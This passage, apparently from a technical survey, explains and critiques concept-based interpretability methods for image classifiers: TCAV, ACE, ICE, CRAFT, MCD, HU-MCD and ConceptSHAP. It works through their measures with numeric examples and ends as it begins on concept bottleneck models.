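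These figures are weaker evidence against TCAV than they appear. TCAR measures the fraction of a class's images that contain the concept, as the network represents it, while TCAV is supposed to measure whether the concept affects the prediction. If every crow has black wings but the network identifies crows by their beaks, a good presence score for "black wings" is 1 and a good sensitivity score is about 0.5. The benchmark treats the presence score as the better answer. TCAR therefore has the same limitation as Net2Vec.

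The comparison also used the penultimate layer, where TCAV is weakest. Crabbé and van der Schaar differentiate the class probability instead of the logit, so the derivative can vary between images even at this layer. But with only two classes, as in the heartbeat data, its sign is still the same for every image if the rest of the network is linear until it computes the probabilities. Even so, some of the TCAV results they report are clearly odd, such as the association between American crows and yellow wings.

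*Concept Gradient* (2022) is closer to a true replacement. It also drops the assumption that concepts are linear, but it still uses derivatives. It represents each concept as a differentiable function and measures how that function relates to the prediction.

### Different answers from different layers

An analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a CAV in one layer and a CAV in a later layer can have the same effect on the network for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet that condition, because most contain steps that replace negative numbers with zero. If a CAV adds 2 to an activation of 3, the value after such a step rises by 2, but if it adds 2 to an activation of −5, the value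 stays at zero, so no fixed vector in the next layer can match the CAV's effect in both cases.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, linear classifiers detected "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. Yet applying TCAV to a late layer indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard", while applying it to earlier layers indicated no sensitivity. They also scored how consistent the layers were for each pair of concept and class, from 0 when the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect to 1 when they all agreed. The average over 16 concepts and 6 classes was 0.87, so layers usually agreed. But 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction to the rest.

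Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and they recommend testing several. *GCAV* (2025) instead combines the CAVs from several layers into one, which gives partial protection against tampering. When attackers altered the example images for "dotted" to disrupt one layer of GoogLeNet, the TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged over layers, the ordinary TCAV score rose by 62% and the combined one by 43%.

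### Concepts that come with other concepts

A CAV labelled "red" may also represent something else. Nicolson and colleagues studied this by generating images of simple shapes with controlled colours and textures. In one version of the dataset, every red shape was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of that class's definition.

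They consider the score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, including those in other colours. This argument isn't conclusive, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could use redness as extra evidence without making any mistakes. The practical problem is that the analyst can't tell from the TCAV score whether the network uses redness or the score is misleading.

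A CAV can also depend on position. In a layer of filters, it has separate weights for each place in the image, so if the example images all have stripes on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to show that a network treats stripes on the left and right differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from that of random CAVs.

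Their most worrying example is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Linear classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random skin images for comparison. Accuracy improved to 60–75% with comparison images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking the concept. But then concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they had the same comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores.

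The images without the concept affect a CAV as much as the images with it, but analysts usually give them far less thought. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show that this dependence lets someone deliberately manipulate a CAV by choosing which non-concept images to use.

### Directions bent by unrelated features

Even with well-chosen images, the direction that best separates the concept images from the others may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations, and a bright background, equally common in both sets of images, raises both by the same amount. A good linear classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel out the background, so its CAV points along (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image moves its activations along (1, 0). If the gradient of the zebra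 logit is (1, 3), the derivative is 1 along the true direction and 1 − 3 = −2 along the CAV, before scaling. TCAV would then treat stripes as lowering the zebra logit for this image, when they actually raise it.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call such unrelated features distractors. To counter them, they subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, the background cancels out and the result is (1, 0). *FastCAV* (2025) uses a vector with the same direction to save computing time. But subtracting averages doesn't help with entangled concepts. If the striped images have brighter backgrounds than the others, the difference between the averages includes the brightness.

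Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images so that they could compute each concept's true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's CAV was. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a wing or a beak, with all other parts random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible when the CAVs were differences of averages, but closer to 0.5 when the CAVs came from classifiers.

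Every method got a perfect result in ResNet18, but this may simply follow from the network's structure. In a standard ResNet18, as in ResNet-50, only averaging and a linear step follow the last block, so every score must be 0 or 1. The measure also treats 0 and 1 as equally good, although a score of 0 would mean that a bird's defining part counts against its class.

Pahde and colleagues' measurements confirm that the classifier-based CAV is still better at separating images with a concept from images without it. They therefore recommend the difference of averages for testing sensitivity and the classifier for detecting whether a concept is present, as a post-hoc concept bottleneck must do.

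## How ACE finds concepts by clustering pieces of images

ACE automates choosing the concepts and collecting example images of them, which TCAV leaves to the analyst. It uses TCAV only at the end, to score the concepts it has found.

### From 50 photographs to a list of concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, for 100 randomly chosen classes. For each class, they took 50 training photographs and split each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. They used SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. The three resolutions are meant to capture objects, parts of objects, and textures. A neural network trained for segmentation would have drawn better outlines but taken more computation, and most such networks couldn't work at several resolutions.

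ACE divides each photograph into 145 segments, which gives 7,250 per class. Inception-V3 needs fixed-size images, so ACE fills the area around each segment with grey and stretches the result to fit, ignoring the segment's original proportions. The network then computes each segment's activations at a late layer, mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

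K-means, a standard clustering method, then places 25 centres among these activations. It assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments' activations, and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. Two segments therefore count as similar if the network responds to them similarly, whether or not they look alike to a person.

Next comes some cleaning up. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. It also discards whole clusters that don't seem typical of the class, such as a cluster made up of pieces of one lawn in one photograph. A cluster survives if it meets any of these conditions:

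- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- It has more than 100 segments.

The last two conditions must refer to a cluster's size before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments. The average cluster starts with 290 segments, so these conditions mostly remove unusually small clusters. TCAV then uses the remaining segments as example images and gives each cluster an importance score for the class.

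### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on about 30 people. In the first experiment, each question showed six images, one of which didn't belong. Participants found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden, with 15 questions of each kind. Both scores were so close to 100% that the test was probably too easy to show which concepts were more coherent.

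The second experiment tested whether people find the concepts meaningful. Participants chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People found the clusters meaningful but often disagreed about what to call them, which matters if a report refers to a concept by name.

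Ghorbani and colleagues report some incoherent clusters, though none ranked among the five most important for any class. They also found near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores. They don't know whether the network represents these as different concepts.

### Basketball without the ball

The most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, so a network could learn to rely on jerseys without making many mistakes on ImageNet. An analyst using TCAV would probably have tested "ball" and "hoop" first, and might never have thought of jerseys. Less surprisingly, the lettering on a police van mattered but the asphalt under it did not, and the lights on a carousel mattered more than the seats.

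A separate experiment supports the jersey result. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images by pasting segments of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. Jerseys alone seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball", as zebra skin was for "zebra". The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly in 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. So for many classes, the network needs the right textures and parts but not the right arrangement.

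They also added and removed concepts in 1,000 validation images. Adding only the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random or reverse order.

These figures depend partly on how much of the picture the concepts cover. Five concepts that cover the whole object will pass both tests, even if they don't show which of its features matter. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts. The tests also replace removed pixels with grey. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that networks behave unpredictably on such unrealistic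 images, so a wrong answer may be a reaction to the grey patches.

### Where the pieces go wrong

SLIC divides a photograph into segments without using the classifier. Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that ACE explains regions of images rather than concepts inside the network. Suppose a network recognises an animal by the outline of its dark ears against a bright sky. SLIC tends to cut along that outline because the colour changes there. The ears and the sky are then in different segments, and the outline may never appear as a concept.

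Another problem is that the network was never trained on images like these segments. A zebra's leg, stretched into a square and surrounded by grey, may produce activations that reflect the stretching and the grey more than the leg. Stretching also removes information about size. ACE put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other, which Ghorbani and colleagues present as a success. Vielhaben and colleagues count the loss of scale as a defect. Both views have merit, because a person would call both objects windows, but ACE could not show that a network uses size to tell a toy car from a real one.

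In ACE, a segment can belong to only one cluster, so a striped leg counts as "stripes" or as "leg" but not both. ACE also discards many segments without measuring how much they mattered to the prediction. Four later methods use different image pieces, group them differently, or both.

### ICE: sums instead of clusters

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method that passes whole images through the network and uses the activations at each position of a late layer as the pieces. Because ICE doesn't cut up the photographs, it needs no grey padding or stretching, and it doesn't rely on a segmentation algorithm that takes no account of the classifier.

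ICE then replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. The activations form a table *V* with one row for each position in each photograph and one column for each filter. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

*V* ≈ *S* · *P*, with no negative numbers in *S* or *P*

Each row of *P* is a direction that represents a concept, and *S* records how strongly each concept is present at each position. Suppose a layer has three filters, and NMF finds the directions (2, 0, 1) for "stripes" and (0, 1, 0) for "grass". A position with activations (4, 3, 2) is then 2 times "stripes" plus 3 times "grass". K-means would have to assign the position to one or the other. Because the entries of *P* and *S* can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them resemble parts of objects.

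Multiplying *S* by *P* gives approximate activations, which the rest of the network can turn into a prediction. Analysts can compare this prediction with the original one to see how much information the concepts lose, a check that ACE does not offer.

ICE works best at the last layer before the averaging and the linear output, where TCAV's count of signs fails. At this layer, each concept has a fixed weight for each class, the product of the concept's direction and the class's output weights. If "stripes" has a weight of 1.5 for "zebra" and an average score of 2 in a photograph, it adds 3 to the zebra logit. ICE can therefore explain single images as well as classes, using both the size and the sign of each concept's effect.

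Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with K-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other that capture as much variation as possible. In their experiment, 157 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five concepts from the same class. The table shows how often they were right; guessing would be right 20% of the time.

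| Network and dataset | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF clearly beat PCA, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The experiment compares grouping methods but doesn't test ACE directly, because the K-means version clustered positions in the layer, whereas ACE clusters segments of images.

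### CRAFT: concepts within concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps NMF but returns to pieces of images. It uses random rectangular crops, which need no grey padding. Modern networks often train on crops, so these pieces should resemble the network's training images more than ACE's segments do, although CRAFT still has to resize them. It also selects photographs by the class the network predicts rather than by their correct label, so it includes photographs that the network wrongly assigns to that class.

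Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The objection doesn't seem to fit the method that Zhang and colleagues describe, which uses the same directions at every position. Two patches of grass would get different concepts only if the network responded to them differently.

A more important change is the recursion that gives CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) its name. Late layers tend to merge different features that indicate the same class, so a concept found there can be a confusing mixture. To split such a concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and applies NMF to their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues showed 73 people crops that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about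 75% of the time.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the output *Y* varies over many repetitions. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*Sᵢ* = E[ Var(*Y* | all random numbers except the *i*th) ] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept *i* changes. Suppose stripes contribute 3 to the zebra logit at full strength, grass contributes 1, and their contributions add up. The variances are then in the ratio 9 to 1, so stripes get an index of 0.9 and grass gets 0.1. Unlike the TCAV score, this index reflects the size of an effect. But it doesn't show its direction, since a concept that contributed −3 would also get 0.9.

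CRAFT shows where each concept appears in an image. It solves a small optimisation problem to find how much of each concept a new image contains. Fel and colleagues worked out how to differentiate the solution with respect to the pixels, so any gradient-based heatmap method can produce a separate map for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT's maps highlighted the ground as "dirt" and the spacesuit's trousers as "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

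To test whether such explanations are useful, Fel and colleagues trained people to predict a network's answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, people who saw no explanations were right 62% of the time, averaged over three sessions, compared with 71% for ACE and 94% for CRAFT. CRAFT still reached 85% without the maps, so better concepts account for much of its lead over ACE. For a classifier of leaves, CRAFT reached 86% and the best heatmap method 85%. For two species of fox, people shown ACE (47%) or CRAFT (52%) did worse than those shown no explanation (60%). Each ACE or CRAFT group had only 22 to 32 people, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that the value of these concepts depends heavily on the task.

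NMF has another weakness, which ICE and CRAFT share. It is fitted to reproduce the activations, not the prediction, and a small error in the activations can change the prediction a lot. If the error is 0.1 in a direction where the class has a weight of 50, the logit changes by 5. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty for any difference between the original class probabilities and those computed from the rebuilt activations. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) presents LAD, which also names its concepts. In the paper's example images, ICE, CRAFT and FACE mostly highlight coarse regions or isolated textures, while LAD picks out named parts and materials. This visual comparison covers only selected classes, so it is weaker evidence than a test with users.

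### MCD: more than one direction per concept

ACE, ICE and CRAFT each represent a concept by a single direction or cluster centre. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive because a network may use several related directions to represent a concept such as fur. MCD instead represents a concept as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions.

Like ICE, MCD starts from the activations at each position of a late layer. It then approximates each activation vector by a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. A vector can easily be written as a sum of others in the same plane, so MCD groups vectors that appear in each other's sums. K-means groups vectors that are close together, so it might split a plane into several pieces. MCD then uses PCA to find the main directions within each of its groups.

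MCD adds one more subspace for everything the concepts miss. Together, the subspaces cover the whole layer, so each activation vector splits into one part per concept plus a remainder. At the last layer, multiplying each part by the class's output weights gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant *b*ₖ. A large remainder would mean that the concepts explain little.

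To measure this for a class, Vielhaben and colleagues compute how much of the weight vector *w* lies outside the concepts:

η = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²

*w*⊥ is the part of *w* at right angles to every concept. If *w* is (3, 4) and the only concept lies along the second axis, *w*⊥ is (3, 0) and η is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64.

In a ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5 across ten ImageNet classes, while a version of ICE based on PCA needed 147. Each MCD concept had 44 dimensions on average, so the 4.8 concepts used about 210 dimensions in total, more than the 147 that PCA used. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's explanations are much more concise, which is true of the number of concepts, but each one is more complicated to understand. The comparison also left out the NMF version of ICE, which Zhang and colleagues recommend.

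### HU-MCD: better outlines and no grey

The original work on MCD did not test whether people can understand its concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues did so in 2025, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, and found that people had trouble telling the concepts of a class apart. Their method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's subspaces and exact sums but, like ACE, cuts photographs into pieces.

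Grobrügge and colleagues divided images with SAM, a much better segmentation tool than the one ACE uses. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, a neural network that can outline an object when a user marks it with a point or a box. Grobrügge and colleagues used it to divide 400 photographs per class into segments, keeping the finest division and ignoring segments that covered less than 1% of an image. They set the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, whereas ACE always uses 25.

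HU-MCD also avoids stretching segments or surrounding them with grey. It passes the whole photograph through the network with a mask that marks the segment, and after each layer it discards the values that depend only on pixels outside the mask. HU-MCD applies the first layer to the unmasked photograph. Filters at the edge of the segment therefore take in a narrow band of pixels around it, which preserves the shape of small objects. When a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the mask slightly so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

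Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. Participants were right 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD. ACE's 43% is far below the 99% in its original experiment, which used a different task. Choosing among concepts of one class is closer to what users of these explanations have to do. HU-MCD can also reveal accidental correlations, as ACE did with the jerseys. One of its concepts for "tailed frog" was a human hand, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph.

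But HU-MCD brings back one of ACE's original problems, because SAM, like SLIC, segments images without using the classifier. SAM's outlines follow what people see as objects, which makes the concepts easier to recognise but doesn't guarantee that the classifier divides up images in the same way. *ConceptScope* (2025) finds that HU-MCD identifies concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes. *ConceptScope* itself uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Without relying on outlines, it separates commercial airplanes from military ones, and landing planes from planes in flight.

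## How ConceptSHAP asks whether a set of concepts is enough

TCAV and ACE score concepts one at a time, so ten concepts can all have high scores and still leave most of a network's predictions unexplained. Yeh and colleagues first measure how much of the classifier's accuracy the whole set of concepts can recover. They use the name ConceptSHAP only for the last step, which divides the credit among the concepts, but later papers use it for the whole method.

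### Recovering the class from concept scores

In ConceptSHAP, a concept is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations at a single position of a late layer. At every position, the method scales the activations to length 1, takes their dot product with each concept, and sets scores below a threshold to zero, because a low score only means the concept is absent. It then rescales each position's scores to length 1. With ten concepts, VGG-16's 25,088 activations for a photograph become 490 concept scores, ten for each of the 49 positions.

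The classifier's later layers take activations as input, so they can't use these scores directly. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small network, *g*, to map the scores back to a full set of activations. It has two layers, the first of which outputs 500 values. The classifier's later layers then compute a prediction from the activations *g* produces. These layers stay fixed, so the test still uses part of the model under study, and only *g* has to be trained.

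The completeness of a set of concepts is

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

where "accuracy from concepts" is the best that any *g* can achieve on validation images, and "chance" is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model with 50 classes is right 90% of the time, and the concepts alone allow 81%. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the completeness is 0.79/0.88, or about 0.9.

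Yeh and colleagues illustrate the definition with an extreme case, a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess. Completeness is 0 until the last concept is added, when it jumps to 1. One reviewer of the paper called this example pathological, since concepts usually carry partial information. The reviewer also worried that searching for concepts would be difficult in such a case, because nothing improves until the set is complete.

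### Finding the concepts

The search adjusts the concept directions and *g* together to make this sum as large as possible:

log P(correct class from concept scores) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

The first term, averaged over the training images, rewards concepts that preserve information about the class. It needs class labels but no concept labels. Optimizing this term alone could produce directions that are useful for classification but don't correspond to anything recognizable in the images.

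To measure closeness, the method finds the *K* patches of training images whose activations lie closest to each concept, and averages their dot products with that concept. People learn what a concept means by looking at these patches, so a closer match makes the concept easier to recognise. Yeh and colleagues set *K* to half the average number of images in a class.

Overlap is the average dot product between different concepts. For example, two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8, so they overlap heavily. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of closeness and overlap relative to accuracy.

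PCA would take less computation to choose directions. Yeh and colleagues prove that it maximises a measure closely related to completeness, but only under conditions that they call extremely stringent. These include that the later layers preserve distances between activations and that the classifier labels every image correctly and with full certainty.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players who contributed different amounts. In ConceptSHAP, the players are concepts and the payoff is completeness. If there are *m* concepts and *C*(*S*) is the completeness of a set *S*, the importance of concept *i* is

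*sᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] · [ *C*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *C*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the concepts in *S* come before concept *i* when all the concepts are added in random order. The second is the completeness gained by adding *i* to *S*. The importance score is therefore a concept's average gain over all possible orders.

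Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, grass alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.8. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Gain from stripes | Gain from grass |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, then grass | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Grass, then stripes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The averages add up to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Simpler measures don't add up to this total. Scoring each concept by what it achieves alone gives 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9 because this counts the shared information twice. Scoring each by the loss when it is removed gives 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7 because this leaves the shared information out. Unlike TCAV scores, Shapley values are shares of a total, the completeness of the set. An analyst can therefore see that stripes account for about two thirds of what the concepts recover, and that the set falls 0.2 short of the model.

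Shapley values are the only scores that add up in this way and also have three other properties. Concepts that always contribute equally get equal scores, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two payoffs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each payoff.

However, a concept's score depends on what else is in the set. If the set consisted of two identical copies of "stripes", each would score 0.3 instead of 0.6, although the network relies on stripes as much as before. A concept can therefore score low because it is redundant, even when the network relies on it. The number of subsets doubles with each added concept, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the scores with KernelSHAP, a standard regression-based method.

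### Importance for one class

To measure importance for a single class, Yeh and colleagues compute the accuracy from concepts and the chance level on images of that class only, but still divide by the model's accuracy above chance on all images. A class's completeness can therefore exceed 1. If concepts recover 98% of the zebras in the 50-class example, completeness for zebras is 0.96/0.88, or 1.09. Using the same divisor for every class makes a concept's class scores average to its overall score, with each class weighted by its number of images. If zebras and horses are equally common, and stripes score 0.7 for zebras and 0.4 for horses, the overall score for stripes is 0.55.

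The stripes concept has a positive score for horses because the absence of stripes in an image helps *g* recognise a horse. Without the concept, *g* would confuse some horses with zebras. ConceptSHAP measures how useful a concept is for classifying a class correctly, but not whether the concept's presence counts for or against that class.

### Shapes with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images in which they knew the relevant concepts. Each of 15 shapes had a one-half chance of appearing in an image, in a random colour and place. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended on only five of the shapes. For example, one label was positive if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The network had five layers of filters and reached 99.9% accuracy after training on 48,000 images.

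Each discovery method then produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common from the list of 15. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges. The table gives the average number of relevant shapes the students found. It also gives an automatic alignment score, which measures how accurately the concepts separate images with and without each relevant shape.

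| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.8 | n/a |

The other methods sometimes returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked an irrelevant shape. ACE was also limited by choosing its five concepts by TCAV score. Adding shape 3 makes the label described above positive if shape 2 is absent and negative if shape 2 is present. The derivatives are therefore positive for some images and negative for others, so the TCAV score can be close to 0.5 even though the shape matters.

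This is good evidence that the search can find the right concepts when they exist as separate, unrelated objects. But the search was easier because the researchers asked for exactly five concepts, the true number, and because the class labels in the objective indicate which shapes matter. PCA and K-means don't use labels.

### Fifty kinds of animal

The test on photographs used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, with 26,905 images for training and 2,965 for evaluation. An Inception-V3 network classified 90% of the test images correctly. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts and removed one concept from any pair with a dot product above 0.95, which left 53.

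Yeh and colleagues report a completeness above 0.9 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ were between 2 and 20. Every other method they tried scored lower, and their own method scored much lower without the accuracy term. The comparison is somewhat circular, since only their method searched for completeness directly.

ACE finds concepts for each class separately, but this search covers all classes together, so classes can share concepts. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. An oval head with large round eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Other concepts showed sky or sea, sand, and grey, asphalt-like ground, so the network may rely partly on backgrounds.

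There is little evidence that people can recognise these concepts. In the study, ten people saw four patches of a concept and had to pick a fifth from three options. They were right 73% of the time for this method, 60% for K-means and 27% for PCA, while guessing would give 33%. Each percentage comes from 30 answers about three concepts, so this method had four more correct answers than K-means. ACE was not in the comparison. The paper's example pictures also show only concepts with closely matching patches, so a concept can add to the completeness score without appearing in the pictures.

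An experiment on film reviews shows that a concept with a smaller effect on predictions can have a higher importance score. Four concepts, each a direction shared by similar ten-word passages, had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified reviews as positive or negative. Yeh and colleagues added passages typical of one concept to the end of each test review. Passages that attacked the film directly lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, while milder negative passages lowered it only to 0.36. The milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the other misses. The four published scores should add up to the completeness of 0.97 but add up to 0.90, perhaps because they are estimates.

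### The right answers or the same answers

Completeness compares the predictions recovered from the concepts with the true labels rather than with the model's own predictions. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, the model is right about the first 90 and the recovered predictions are right about the last 90. Both are 90% accurate, so the completeness is 1, although they disagree on 20 photographs. The measure is least suitable for the model's mistakes, which an analyst may most want to understand. If the model labels a wolf "husky" because of snow in the background, and the concepts lead to the same label, completeness counts this as an error.

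Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, propose a stricter measure. Their completeness error is the smallest average difference between the model's outputs and anything that a function of the concept scores could produce. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* · reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts, and the fidelity error is the resulting difference in the outputs. The fidelity error is at most *L* times the reconstruction error, where *L* is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change. Concepts that rebuild the activations perfectly are therefore complete. In a ResNet-50, the fidelity error just before the final layer was about a quarter of its upper limit, because most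 reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

FACE applies the same principle while searching for concepts, by penalising changes in the class probabilities. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and ran its final layer on activations rebuilt from the concepts. The network still classified 40% of the train images correctly with CRAFT's concepts, and all of them with FACE's. The penalty also limits how much the probabilities can change. If it is 0.02, the absolute differences across all classes add up to at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2.

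### What the learned mapping contributes

Even if *g* matched the model's outputs perfectly, the explanation could omit information that *g* uses. Because *g* receives a separate score for each concept at every position, it can learn that a horizontal band of stripes above four narrow ones means "zebra", and so recognise the animal partly by its shape. Shape then contributes to the completeness score, but the explanation attributes most of the accuracy to stripes and grass and doesn't mention shape.

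Kumar and Ahuja argue that the step from concepts to prediction should be simple enough for a reader to do. In their test, *g* has about a million parameters. It also doesn't use the importance scores, so replacing those scores with random numbers would leave the completeness unchanged. They report that *g* recovered predictions far better from random concepts than from the classifier's own weights, a serious failure for a measure of explanations.

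A flexible mapping may not be necessary. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts, including NMF, K-means and PCA, each of which has its own formula for rebuilding activations. Training a new mapping from concepts to outputs reduced the error by at most about 9%. MCD needs no such mapping at the last layer, where it computes completeness from the classifier's weights. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ConceptSHAP for basing concept importance on an approximation of the model.

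### Shapley values with other concepts

The Shapley importance score doesn't depend on how an analyst obtained the concepts. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies it to predefined concepts, using directions that TCAV fits to labelled examples. In their review, Shams Khoozani and colleagues mark ConceptSHAP "no" for predefined concepts, which is correct for the original search but not for the importance score.

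*PiCo* (2026), which studies models of geographic data, computes Shapley values for single predictions. It fits a second classifier to the scores of predefined physical concepts and divides that classifier's class probabilities among the concepts, so the values describe the second classifier and not the original. *PiCo* then takes absolute values and rescales them to add up to 1 for each class. Their total is 1 even if the concepts explain very little, so it can't show whether the set of concepts is enough, whereas the total of the original ConceptSHAP scores can.

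## How a concept bottleneck model predicts through labelled concepts

Unlike the previous four methods, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in. One network, the encoder *g*, turns an image into one score per concept. A second, usually much smaller model, *f*, computes the class from those scores alone. To build a CBM, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one output per concept, and train those outputs to match concept labels. Only training requires the labels, because the finished model predicts a new image's concepts.

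Koh and colleagues cite early versions of the idea from 2009, which recognised faces and animals through intermediate attributes. Networks trained directly from image to class later overtook these systems in accuracy, but the idea has since become popular again. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than 100 papers on CBMs, about half from 2025. They point out that the design assumes the concepts capture everything in the image that matters for the class. If two sparrows differ only in their tails and no concept describes tails, *f* can't distinguish them even with perfect concept scores.

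### Three ways to train the two parts

Let *x* be an image, *c* its concept labels and *y* its class. The class loss *L*₁ measures how far a prediction is from the true class, and the concept loss *L*₂ measures how far the concept scores are from their labels. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, each of which minimises its losses over all the training images:

| Scheme | Loss for the encoder *g* | Loss for the class model *f* |
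|---|---|---|
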